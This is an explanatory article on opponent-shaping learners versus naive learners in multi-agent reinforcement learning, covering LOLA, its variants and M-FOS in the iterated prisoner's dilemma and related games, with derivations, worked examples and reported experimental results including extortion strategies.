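# Opponent-shaping learners and naive learners in multi-agent reinforcement learning

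## What is a naive learner, and why do two of them end up defecting?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in the same environment, each adjusting its behaviour to collect more reward. The simplest approach is to give each agent a learning method built for a single agent. The agent then treats the others as part of the environment, which the method assumes stays the same while the agent learns. An agent that learns this way is a naive learner. An opponent-shaping learner, or shaper, takes into account that the others are also learning, and chooses its behaviour partly to influence what they learn. "Opponent" here means any other agent, friendly or not.

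The difference matters most in social dilemmas, where everyone is worse off if everyone acts selfishly. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. When two naive learners play it repeatedly, they usually end up defecting, which is bad for both.

### The naive update

A *policy* gives the probability that an agent takes each action in each situation. Adjustable numbers called parameters determine these probabilities. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with a discount that multiplies a reward *t* rounds ahead by γ^t, where γ is below 1. At γ = 0.96, a reward ten rounds away counts for about two thirds of its original value. A steady reward of *x* per round adds up to *x*/(1 − γ), so researchers often multiply returns by 1 − γ to get an average per round.

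With two agents, each return depends on both policies. Write V₁(θ₁, θ₂) for the return of agent 1 when the agents' parameters are θ₁ and θ₂. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, define the naive learner by the update

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

Here ∇₁V₁ is the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change of θ₁ raises V₁ fastest, and δ is the step size. Agent 2 updates θ₂ at the same time and in the same way to raise V₂. Agent 1's formula treats θ₂ as fixed, even though it is about to change. In games too large for an exact gradient, agents estimate it from sampled episodes, which adds noise but still doesn't account for the other agent's update.

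A Q-learner is also naive because, like a gradient learner, it treats the other player as a fixed source of rewards. It keeps a running estimate of the return that follows each action in each situation, and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. With the payoffs of Foerster and colleagues, a player receives:

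| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1 | −3 |
| **Defect** | 0 | −2 |

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1, whatever the other does, and raises the other player's by 2. If the game is played once, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing alone. Other papers use different numbers. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) adds 2 to every entry, so that mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. This leaves every gradient unchanged, but −1, which is the payoff for mutual cooperation in the table used here, becomes the payoff for cooperating while the other player defects.

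In the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), two players play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and see each other's past moves. Most work on shaping uses memory-one policies, which depend only on the previous round. Such a policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round (CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move first). Always-defect is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0).

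### Why the gradient points to defection

Suppose both agents start with all five probabilities at 0.5. Agent 1's expected reward this round is ½(−1) + ½(−3) = −2 if it cooperates and ½(0) + ½(−2) = −1 if it defects. The choice has no later consequences, because the other agent will cooperate with probability 0.5 next round whatever happens in this one. Defecting is therefore better by 1 in every situation.

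The gradient is therefore negative in all five entries, and the size of each entry depends only on how often its situation comes up. The first round happens once, so its entry is −1. Each of the four later situations has probability ¼ in every later round, so its total discounted weight is ¼ · γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.96 that is 6, so the other four entries are −6 each. Agent 2's gradient is the same, so both agents move towards defection.

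Q-learning leads to the same result here. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) point out in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that always-defect is the only policy a Q-learner can converge to against an opponent that cooperates or defects with equal probability in every situation.

Against a tit-for-tat opponent, a player who always cooperates gets −1 per round, for a return of −1/(1 − γ). A player who always defects gets 0 in the first round and −2 in every later round, for a return of −2γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating gives the higher return if γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0.96, the returns are −25 for cooperating and −48 for defecting. Defecting once and then returning to cooperation replaces rewards of −1 and −1 with 0 and −3, which also lowers the return if γ is above 0.5.

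A naive learner will learn to cooperate if the other agent already reciprocates enough. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) gives the threshold for policies that respond only to the other player's last move. It measures reciprocity as the probability of cooperating after the other player cooperated, minus the probability of cooperating after the other player defected. A coin-tosser has reciprocity 0 and tit-for-tat has 1. Each extra unit of cooperation lowers a player's payoff by *c* and brings back *b* times the other's reciprocity, so without discounting the naive gradient points toward cooperation only when that reciprocity exceeds *c*/*b*. In the table above, *c* is 1 and *b* is 2, so the threshold is one half. With discounting, γ times the reciprocity must exceed one half because the other player's response comes a round later. For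 tit-for-tat, this is again the condition γ > 0.5.

This largely explains why random starts end in defection. If a player's two response probabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the chance that their difference exceeds one half is only 1 in 8. The chance that this happens for both players is 1 in 64. If it happens for only one player, the other learns to cooperate for a while, but the first player's own gradient still points towards defection.

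Experiments show the same result. Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of naive learners with exact gradients, and the average reward was −1.98 per round, where mutual cooperation pays −1 and mutual defection −2. One cooperative pair in 50 would produce that average. Estimated gradients also gave −1.98. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary policy gradient reached cooperation in 8% of 100 runs. Longer memory does not prevent defection. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), agents that conditioned on the whole history of a 100-round game still ended up in mutual defection when they met only each other in training.

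### Many equilibria and a moving target

The IPD has equilibria that are better for both learners than mutual defection, so they don't defect for lack of a better one. Each player can guarantee itself an average of at least −2 by always defecting. According to the folk theorem, if the players care enough about the future, nearly any pair of averages that the game can produce and that gives both players more than −2 is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium. The players can sustain such an outcome by following a pattern of moves and defecting against whoever departs from it. The infinitely many equilibria include mutual tit-for-tat, which gives each player −1 per round, and mutual always-defect, which gives each −2.

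Meulemans and colleagues separate two difficulties that this creates for learning agents. The first is non-stationarity. Each agent's environment contains the other agent, whose policy keeps changing, so an agent may be improving its reply to a policy that no longer exists. The second is equilibrium selection. Learning can converge to an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another one. Two naive learners in the IPD mostly suffer from the second difficulty, because they converge to mutual defection. Shcherbinin and colleagues describe this using basins of attraction. An equilibrium's basin is the set of starting policies from which learning leads to it. Proofs that policy gradient converges near a stable equilibrium apply only once learning is inside the right basin, and they do not establish which basin learning will be in.

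The equilibrium that naive learners reach depends on the learning rule as well as the game, and some of them reach cooperation. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) reports that, with one round of memory and deterministic policies, three symmetric equilibria are possible for Q-learners that occasionally try a random move. These are always-defect; grim trigger, which cooperates only after mutual cooperation; and win-stay, lose-shift (also known as Pavlov), which cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round.

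Tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium, but it is missing from this list because it is a best reply to itself only while cooperation is unbroken. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they fall into alternating retaliation, and for γ above 0.5 the injured player would do better to ignore the defection and keep cooperating. Exploration produces such mistakes, so tit-for-tat stops being a best reply to itself once they occur.

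Bertrand and colleagues prove that Q-learners can move from always-defect to Pavlov. Their proof requires high initial estimates of the return from cooperating, and it applies to self-play in which both players act from one shared table of estimates. It also requires payoffs that make Pavlov an equilibrium, which it is only if the discount factor γ exceeds the gain from defecting on a cooperator divided by the gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In the table above that ratio is 1, so Pavlov is not an equilibrium for any discount factor below 1.

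Meylahn and Schäfer study two Q-learners that do not share a table. The learners keep exploring at a constant rate and never converge, yet for some payoffs and discount factors they spend most of their time in cooperative policies. A policy lasts until random fluctuations reverse its ranking of the two actions, which tends to take longer when the gap between their estimated values is wide.

Gradient learners can also avoid mutual defection in a large population, though two of them facing each other usually still defect. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 gradient learners, all playing each other, with payoffs of 0.5 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. When every agent had the same learning rate, the population ended in unconditional defection. When rates varied widely, it ended near generous tit-for-tat, which always returns cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection, even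 though the agents were just as selfish and short-sighted. Slow learners still had high reciprocity by the time the fast ones had stopped forgiving, which was enough to reverse the gradient. Random noise in the updates had a similar effect in a population, but an isolated pair of noisy learners still ended in mutual defection.

### Three other games

Later experiments also use iterated matching pennies, Chicken and the Coin Game.

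In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. One player wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The only equilibrium of a single round is for both to choose at random with equal odds. There is no bad equilibrium to avoid, so the only difficulty is that each player's opponent keeps changing as it learns. In experiments by Foerster and colleagues, naive learners drifted into nearly deterministic policies. These are easy to exploit, the other player learned to do so, and training never became stable.

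In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. A driver does best by going straight while the other swerves. Both swerving is tolerable, and both going straight is the worst outcome for both. A single round has two equilibria in which one player swerves and the other goes straight, and the players disagree about which is better. A player who convinces the other that it will go straight wins, but if both try this, they crash. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to an aggressive opponent is to give way.

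The Coin Game extends the prisoner's dilemma over many moves. A red agent and a blue agent move around a grid that holds one coin, either red or blue. When an agent picks it up, a new coin appears at a random place. An agent gets 1 point for any coin, but if it takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2. Two agents that take every coin they can average 0 points, and they would score higher if each took only its own colour. To cooperate, an agent has to learn a way of moving around the grid through a neural network, and no formula gives the exact return. Naive learners collect coins regardless of colour.

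### Predicting the other agent and influencing it

An obvious fix is to let an agent look ahead. Agent 1 could work out the other's next parameters, θ₂′ = θ₂ + η · ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂), where η is the other's step size, and then improve its reply to θ₂′ instead of θ₂. Foerster and colleagues credit Zhang and Lesser with an earlier method like this. It helps with the moving target, since the agent no longer responds to an outdated policy, but it doesn't make cooperation the better choice in the worked example above. If the coin-tosser is about to cooperate with probability 0.45 instead of 0.5, cooperating against it yields −2.1 and defecting yields −1.1, so defection is still better by 1.

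The prediction treats θ₂′as a constant, but θ₂′ depends on θ₁, because agent 2 computes its gradient against agent 1's current policy. A learner can account for this dependence when it computes its own gradient, as Foerster and colleagues did with their method, LOLA. The dependence is strong in the IPD, where agent 2 learns to defect while agent 1's reciprocity is below the threshold. If agent 1 raises its reciprocity above the threshold, the sign of agent 2's gradient flips and agent 2 learns to cooperate. Agent 1 then gains 2 each time agent 2 cooperates. Neither the naive gradient nor the gradient of an agent that only predicts θ₂′ includes that gain.

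## How does a learner take account of its effect on another's learning?

LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, changes the quantity that agent 1 tries to raise. A naive learner raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its return against the other agent's current policy. A LOLA learner raises its return against the policy that the other agent will have after its next update. Foerster and colleagues assumed that this next update would be a naive one:

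Δθ₂ = η · ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

Agent 1 then tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). The simulated update Δθ₂ is a look-ahead step. Agent 2 makes its real update separately, and its real step size may differ from η, the step size agent 1 assumes. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) call η the look-ahead rate to distinguish it from the real step size.

### Deriving the update

When Δθ₂ is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives a good approximation of the new return. It takes the old return and adds the change in each of agent 2's parameters, multiplied by the effect of that parameter on agent 1's return:

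V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

The raised T means the two lists of numbers are multiplied entry by entry and the products are added up. Agent 1 differentiates this expression with respect to θ₁ to find its best direction. The first part gives the naive gradient, ∇₁V₁. Both factors in the second part depend on θ₁, so the product rule gives two more terms.

The *prediction term* is (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₁. It corrects the naive gradient for the fact that agent 2 is about to move.

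The *shaping term* is η · (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂. It comes from differentiating through Δθ₂, and it has three factors:

- ∇₂V₁ is what agent 1 wants from agent 2. It has one entry for each of agent 2's parameters, which gives the change in agent 1's return if that parameter rises a little.
- ∇₁∇₂V₂ is the cross-derivative, which measures agent 1's influence. Agent 2 follows its own gradient, ∇₂V₂, and the cross-derivative gives the change in that gradient when agent 1 changes its policy. With memory-one policies it is a table of 25 numbers, one for each pair of parameters.
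- η is how far agent 2 will move along its gradient.

The shaping term is large when agent 2's behavior affects agent 1's return and agent 1 can change what agent 2 learns to do. The term is zero if either effect is absent.

Foerster and colleagues left out the prediction term because they wanted to focus on shaping. Their update is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∇₁V₁ + δη · (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, put the prediction term back. They also gave the name LookAhead to Zhang and Lesser's earlier method, which predicts without shaping. The methods differ only in the terms they keep:

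| Method | Naive gradient | Prediction term | Shaping term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | yes | no | no |
| LookAhead | yes | yes | no |
| LOLA, 2017 version | yes | no | yes |
| LOLA, 2018 version | yes | yes | yes |

Letcher and colleagues compared these methods in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs and discount factor of the 2017 paper. LOLA mostly learned tit-for-tat, while LookAhead mostly defected, as naive learners did. The shaping term is the only difference between LookAhead and their version of LOLA, so this is good evidence that the term produces the cooperation.

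A learner can also skip the Taylor expansion and differentiate V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) directly. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, prefer this version, which they found easier to program and more consistent in its results.

### An invented example

A made-up game with one parameter per agent shows the arithmetic. Agent 1 chooses x, which is how strongly it rewards agent 2 for cooperating. Agent 2 chooses y, which is how often it cooperates. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1, and the returns are

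V₁ = 2y − xy and V₂ = 3xy − y.

When agent 2 cooperates, agent 1's payoff rises by 2 and agent 2's falls by 1. The reward lowers agent 1's payoff by x and raises agent 2's by 3x.

Suppose x and y both start at 0.5. Agent 1's naive gradient is −y, or −0.5, because with y fixed the reward only lowers agent 1's return. Agent 2's gradient is 3x − 1, or 0.5, so it is learning to cooperate more. If both agents are naive and take small steps, x falls, and once it drops below 1/3 agent 2 starts to cooperate less. They end at x = 0 and y = 0 with a return of 0 each, down from 0.75 for agent 1 and 0.25 for agent 2.

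Agent 1 gains 2 − x, or 1.5, per unit of y, and each unit of x raises agent 2's gradient by 3 (the cross-derivative). The shaping term is therefore 1.5 × 3 × η = 4.5η. Adding it brings the total gradient for x to −0.5 + 4.5η, which is positive when η exceeds 1/9. Agent 1 then learns to give larger rewards, because it expects the gain from extra cooperation to outweigh what it gives away. Including the prediction term would add −0.5η, since more cooperation means more rewards to give, and would raise the threshold to 1/8.

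If agent 1 assumes a rate of 1/4 and uses the 2017 version, y rises to 1 and x settles at 2/3. Agent 1 then gets a return of 4/3 and agent 2 gets 1, so both do better than two naive learners would. But x is higher than it needs to be, since agent 2 would keep cooperating at any x above 1/3. The formula still includes the effect of x on y even after y has reached its maximum of 1. A higher assumed rate would raise x further, so a shaper's behaviour can depend heavily on how fast it assumes the other agent learns.

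### Why the update points to tit-for-tat

The same calculation applies to the two coin-tossers in the IPD, who cooperate with probability 0.5 in every situation. Their naive gradient was −1 for the first round and −6 for each of the four later situations, so naive learning moves both players toward defection in all five.

Suppose agent 1 becomes slightly more likely to cooperate after CC, where both players have just cooperated. Agent 2 then gets a little more in return when it cooperates, which shifts its gradient towards cooperation in all five of its situations. The shift is γ for the first round and 6γ for each of the others, because the later situations come up six times as much in discounted terms. Agent 1 gains 2 from each extra act of cooperation by agent 2, so the entries of ∇₂V₁ are 2 for the first round and 12 for each of the others. The sum of the products is 2γ + 4 × 72γ = 290γ,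 or about 278 at γ = 0.96. Agent 1's extra cooperation also changes how often agent 2 meets each situation, which raises two entries of agent 2's gradient by 3γ and lowers two others by 3γ. These changes cancel in the sum because all four entries are weighted by 12.

The shaping term is therefore about +278η for CC and DC, the situations in which agent 2 has just cooperated. It is about −278η for CD and DD, because cooperating after a defection rewards the defection. It is 0 for the first round, since agent 2 has not yet acted. Once η exceeds about 0.022, agent 1's total gradient is positive after agent 2 cooperates and negative after it defects. This is the direction of tit-for-tat, although the gradient's first-round entry is still −1 at the start.

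The prediction term can't do this, because it leaves defection the better choice in every situation.

Experiments by Zhao and colleagues agree with the calculation. From nearly random starting policies, and with a large enough η, LOLA always moved towards a policy of cooperating only when the other agent had just cooperated. The threshold of 0.022 applies when the policy's parameters are the probabilities themselves, and other ways of writing the policy give other thresholds.

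### Estimating the update from play

In games too large for exact derivatives, the naive gradient needs only a standard policy-gradient estimate, but the cross-derivative needs a new one. Foerster and colleagues derived it as the average, over many episodes, of

Σₜ γᵗ rₜ · G₁(t) G₂(t)ᵀ.

Here rₜ is agent 2's reward in round t. G₁(t) is the sum, over all rounds up to t, of the gradient of the log-probability of agent 1's action. Moving agent 1's parameters in this direction would make the actions it has taken more likely. G₂(t) is the same for agent 2. If agent 2 tends to earn more in episodes where it cooperates and agent 1 reciprocates, the entry for agent 1's reciprocity parameter and agent 2's cooperation parameter is positive. More reciprocity from agent 1 would then strengthen agent 2's gradient towards cooperation.

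This estimate is correct on average and works for neural networks as well as tables of probabilities. Agents play a batch of episodes with fixed policies, then update them before the next. In the 2017 experiments, each batch had 4,000 episodes.

The formula requires agent 2's parameters, which agent 1 often can't access. Foerster and colleagues therefore added a version with opponent modelling. Agent 1 observes agent 2's play, fits a policy that makes the observed actions as likely as possible, and uses the fitted parameters in place of the real ones. Because agent 2 is still learning, agent 1 keeps refitting the policy to recent play. Agent 1 still needs agent 2's rewards, which appear in the estimate of the cross-derivative.

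### The 2017 experiments

Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of naive learners and 50 pairs of LOLA learners on each of two games, the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD) and iterated matching pennies, with both exact and estimated gradients. The discount factor was 0.96 in the IPD and 0.9 in matching pennies. In the IPD, each player receives −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. In matching pennies, the average reward is always 0, so the useful measure is how much rewards vary between runs.

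| Pair | IPD: probability of tit-for-tat | IPD: mean reward | Pennies: probability of equilibrium play | Pennies: standard deviation of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact | 20.8% | −1.98 | 0.0% | 0.37 |
| LOLA, exact | 81.0% | −1.06 | 98.8% | 0.02 |
| Naive, estimated | 20.0% | −1.98 | 13.2% | 0.19 |
| LOLA, estimated | 66.4% | −1.17 | 93.2% | 0.06 |

The rewards are clearer evidence than the tit-for-tat figures, and they show that LOLA pairs got most of the way from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. If a fifth of the naive pairs had really played tit-for-tat with each other, their average reward would have been about −1.8. It was −1.98, and with exact gradients their final policies defected in every situation. Later experiments by Letcher and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues also found tit-for-tat when LOLA learners used simple tables of probabilities. The cooperation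 between two LOLA learners needs a separate explanation, because each assumes that the other is a naive learner, and neither is.

A LOLA learner includes the other agent's next update in its calculation, so in matching pennies it takes account of what it would lose by becoming predictable. Foerster and colleagues suggest that this is why pairs of LOLA learners settled on playing heads and tails with equal probability, while pairs of naive learners did not.

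In the third game, the Coin Game, each agent's policy was a recurrent neural network. Across 10 training runs, about 80% of the coins that LOLA learners picked up were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when they had to estimate the other agent's parameters (opponent modelling). Naive learners collect coins regardless of colour, which would give 50%, so most of the cooperation was lost.

Zhao and colleagues found bugs in the original Coin Game code, including one that settled every tie in favour of the red agent, and concluded that these results were irreproducible. In their corrected game, LOLA learners quickly learned to defect all the time and then became unstable. The experiment also used a different network, shorter episodes and a newer estimator, so it doesn't show what the 2017 version would have done without the bugs. Still, these findings remove the main early evidence that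 LOLA works beyond small repeated games.

### LOLA against naive learners and others

Foerster and colleagues also paired a LOLA learner with a naive learner in the IPD, again with exact gradients. The table gives the average reward per round of the agent in each row:

| | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA learner |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA learner** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

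When a LOLA learner played a naive learner, the LOLA learner scored −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Compared with two naive learners playing each other, the LOLA learner gained 0.71 and the naive learner 0.45. So the LOLA learner led the naive one towards cooperation and benefited more from it.

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), an agent does better with LOLA than with naive learning, whichever of the two the other agent uses. Switching from naive learning to LOLA raises its reward from −1.99 to −1.28 against a naive learner, and from −1.54 to −1.04 against a LOLA learner. The comparison covers only this one game, and Foerster and colleagues left open whether an adversary that searched more widely than a gradient learner could exploit LOLA.

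They then ran a round-robin tournament against four older learning algorithms. Two were Q-learners, one estimating the value of its own actions and the other the value of both players' joint actions. The third, policy hill-climbing, gradually shifts its policy towards the action with the highest estimated value. The fourth, WoLF ("Win or Learn Fast"), varies its learning rate depending on whether it is winning. Every pair played 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds.

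LOLA had the highest average return in the IPD and came near the middle in matching pennies. The IPD result is encouraging because none of the four algorithms takes exactly the gradient step that LOLA predicts, but the average doesn't show how LOLA earned its score against each opponent. The matching pennies result is less surprising, since an agent that plays heads and tails with equal odds neither wins nor loses on average.

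### What the method assumes

LOLA needs a lot of information about the other agent, including its parameters. When agent 1 has no access to agent 2's parameters, it can use opponent modelling to estimate them from agent 2's behaviour. However, Zhao and colleagues found that two sets of parameters can produce exactly the same behaviour and still lead to different LOLA updates. Agent 1 cannot tell from behaviour alone which set agent 2 uses, so its update may differ from the one it would make with the true parameters.

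What LOLA learns can depend on how the parameters describe the policy, because this affects each gradient step. If one parameter controls several probabilities, a small step in it changes all of them. Zhao and colleagues tested this in the memory-one IPD, with payoffs equivalent to those of the 2017 paper. With a separate parameter for each of the five probabilities, LOLA learned perfect tit-for-tat in all 20 runs. They then mixed the parameters so that one of them also affected the other four probabilities. The agents could still express all the same policies, but LOLA never found tit-for-tat. With small neural networks, the average probability of cooperating after mutual cooperation was only 0.41.

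Proximal LOLA, or POLA, limits each update by how much it changes behaviour instead of how much it changes the parameters. In its ideal form, two agents that behave the same way before an update also behave the same way after it. The practical version only approximates this, but it reached tit-for-tat much more often than LOLA with neural networks and mixed parameters. This suggests that LOLA's failures came at least partly from its dependence on parameters, and the results still support the basic idea of shaping.

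LOLA also assumes that the other agent's learning rule and learning rate are known. It assumes that the other agent makes a naive update, which is wrong if that agent is also a LOLA learner. Willi and colleagues call this problem inconsistency. Second-order LOLA tries to correct it by assuming that the other agent uses LOLA.

Even when LOLA assumes the right learning rule, it looks only one update ahead, so it can miss a strategy that lowers its reward now and changes the other agent's behaviour only after many updates. *DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) extended LOLA to several look-ahead steps. Agent 1 simulates an update to the other agent's policy, plays new simulated episodes against the updated policy, and repeats this for each further step. It then differentiates through the whole chain of updates. Each extra step needs more simulated play, and the method still relies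 on the assumed learning rule.

The remaining problem is that the estimate of the cross-derivative is noisy. It multiplies two sums that both vary randomly from episode to episode, so averaging out the noise takes many episodes. Automatic differentiation software makes the estimation harder because the usual shortcut treats sampled rewards as constants, which gives the right first derivative but can lose terms when the software differentiates again.

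DiCE avoids this by multiplying each reward by a factor that always equals 1 but has the right derivatives. With batches of 64 episodes in the IPD, about a sixtieth of the original batch size, LOLA with DiCE learned to cooperate, while the original LOLA didn't learn stably. *Loaded DiCE* (2019) added a way to reduce the noise in second and higher derivatives by subtracting a baseline, such as the return the agent expected.

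Zhao and colleagues used the improved estimator to train LOLA learners in an IPD, with neural networks that could remember the whole history and batches of 2,000 episodes. The learners sometimes learned to reciprocate, but even with better estimates they often ended up always defecting.

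## How far can a shaper exploit a naive learner?

When a LOLA learner played a naive learner in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, both did better than two naive learners would, and the LOLA learner took more of the gain. A shaper can enlarge its share through extortion, a policy that makes cooperation worthwhile for the other player while the shaper keeps most of the benefit. It can also keep changing its policy faster than the other player can learn. There is a mathematical limit to how much a fixed policy can extort, but a shaper that keeps changing its policy can exceed that limit and leave the naive learner worse off than mutual defection would.

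### Extortion by a fixed policy

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can force a linear relation between the two average payoffs, whatever the other player does. A player's surplus is its average payoff minus P, the payoff for mutual defection. Under an extortionate policy, player X gets a fixed multiple of player Y's surplus:

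s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P).

Here s_X and s_Y are the average payoffs per round, and χ > 1 is the extortion factor. If mutual cooperation gives each player −1, mutual defection gives each player −2, and χ is 3, the relation is s_X + 2 = 3(s_Y + 2).

One policy that enforces it cooperates with probability 0.8 after CC, 0.3 after CD, 0.5 after DC and 0 after DD, with X's own move first:

| Last round | X's surplus | Y's surplus | X's surplus minus 3 × Y's | X's next probability of cooperating | Change from X's last move |
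|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| CD | −1 | 2 | −7 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| DC | 2 | −1 | 5 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column counts X's last move as 1 if X cooperated and 0 if it defected. Every entry is one tenth of the entry in the fourth column. X's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever, so in a long game the changes in the last column average zero. The fourth column must then average zero too, which is the relation above. Y's behaviour affects how often each row occurs but doesn't change the relation. Press and Dyson proved the same thing using a determinant that equals zero for these policies, which is why they called the policies zero-determinant strategies.

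The relation holds exactly in an endless game without discounting. For a factor of 3, the scale of one tenth could be replaced by any positive scale up to one seventh, which would still give valid probabilities and the same split.

Cooperating is still Y's best reply. Each act of cooperation lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so if X cooperates in a fraction x of rounds and Y in a fraction y, their surpluses are 2y − x and 2x − y. Putting these into the relation gives x = 5y/7, so Y's surplus is 3y/7 and X's is 9y/7. Both are largest when Y always cooperates, which gives Y about −1.57 per round and X about −0.71. If Y always defects, both get −2.

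The policy above returns five sevenths of Y's cooperation, and a naive learner moves towards cooperation only if more than half is returned. As the extortion factor grows, the returned fraction falls towards one half, X's payoff rises towards −0.5 and Y's falls towards −2. No fixed policy can average more than −0.5 against a player that replies optimally, because that player can guarantee itself −2 by always defecting. An extorter close to this limit gives the other player almost no incentive to cooperate.

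Press and Dyson also simulated a player that climbs the gradient of its own score, as a naive learner does. In their game, each player scored 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. The extorter used an extortion factor of 5, and the runs differed in how easily the learner could change each of its probabilities of cooperating. In all ten runs shown, the learner ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 against the extorter's 3.94. They did not prove that this always happens.

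Neither a longer memory nor rapid policy changes would help the other player. It can escape extortion only by making the extorter change. A player that knows the extorter might adapt could refuse to cooperate, lowering both players' payoffs, in the hope of a better split. A naive learner has no reason to try this because it treats the extorter as fixed. Extortion also fails against another extorter. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) points out that two extorters hold each other to a surplus of zero.

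Other zero-determinant strategies let X set Y's score anywhere between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, whatever Y does. Press and Dyson suggested that X could guide Y's learning by switching between these strategies to reward any behaviour it wanted. They did not give an algorithm for finding a good sequence of switches.

### Learning to shape by trial and error

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, introduced an algorithm that can find one. Model-Free Opponent Shaping, or M-FOS, treats the other agent's whole learning process as a game of its own, called the meta-game. Each step of the meta-game is an inner episode, meaning one play of the underlying game:

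- The *state* is the pair of policies that the two agents used in the last inner episode. With memory-one policies in the IPD, this is ten numbers.
- The *action* is the complete policy that M-FOS will use in the next inner episode.
- The *reward* is M-FOS's return from that episode.

In the IPD, a meta-episode consists of 100 inner episodes, and the other agent updates its policy between episodes. M-FOS chooses its own policies with a neural network, the meta-policy, which stays fixed during the meta-episode. Training then adjusts the network to increase the total reward, and the next meta-episode starts with new random policies. A choice that loses reward in one episode can therefore increase the total if it makes the other agent more cooperative in later ones.

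LOLA has to differentiate through the other agent's update, but M-FOS does not. Let w be the parameters of the meta-policy, π_w. In episode t, let sₜ be the state and aₜ the policy that M-FOS chooses, and let Rₜ be the sum of its rewards from that episode to the end of the meta-episode. The gradient of the expected total is the average, over many meta-episodes, of

Σₜ Rₜ · ∇_w log π_w(aₜ | sₜ).

M-FOS updates its parameters w to make choices followed by high rewards more likely. The other agent's learning rule affects which states come next but does not contain w, so it contributes zero when M-FOS differentiates the log-probability of a whole meta-episode with respect to w. Shaping still affects the rewards, so M-FOS only has to observe what happens after each choice.

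Lu and colleagues trained the meta-policy with either proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update, or a genetic algorithm, which tries many randomly altered copies of the network and keeps the best.

M-FOS needs a great deal of experience because it has to train against many fresh copies of the learner, shaping each from the beginning. This is easy in a simulation but hard with a learner that exists only once. In the matrix games, M-FOS also observed the other agent's exact policy, although it did not need to know that agent's learning rule or rewards. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) uses a similar arrangement with language models, where the shaper updates only after observing several updates by a naive learner.

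### M-FOS against a naive learner

Lu and colleagues used exact returns, a discount factor of 0.96 and the same payoffs as above (−1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection). Two naive learners playing each other averaged −1.98. The table shows the results for a naive learner against a shaper. The cooperation rates are calculated from the scores, using the two surpluses 2y − x and 2x − y, and were not measured by Lu and colleagues.

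| Shaper | Shaper's score | Naive learner's score | Shaper's cooperation rate | Naive learner's cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 | 55% | 63% |
| M-FOS, genetic algorithm | −0.745 | −1.69 | 63% | 94% |
| M-FOS, PPO | −0.51 | −2.14 | 40% | 95% |

Both versions of M-FOS got the naive learner to cooperate almost all the time. With the genetic algorithm, the payoffs were split much as they would be by a fixed extorter with a factor of about 4, and the naive learner still did better than it would have against another naive learner. With PPO, M-FOS returned less than half of the cooperation it received, and the naive learner did worse than under mutual defection. The main results table of the M-FOS paper reports only the better optimiser for each pairing, so it includes M-FOS's score of −0.51 with PPO but omits its −0.745 with the genetic algorithm.

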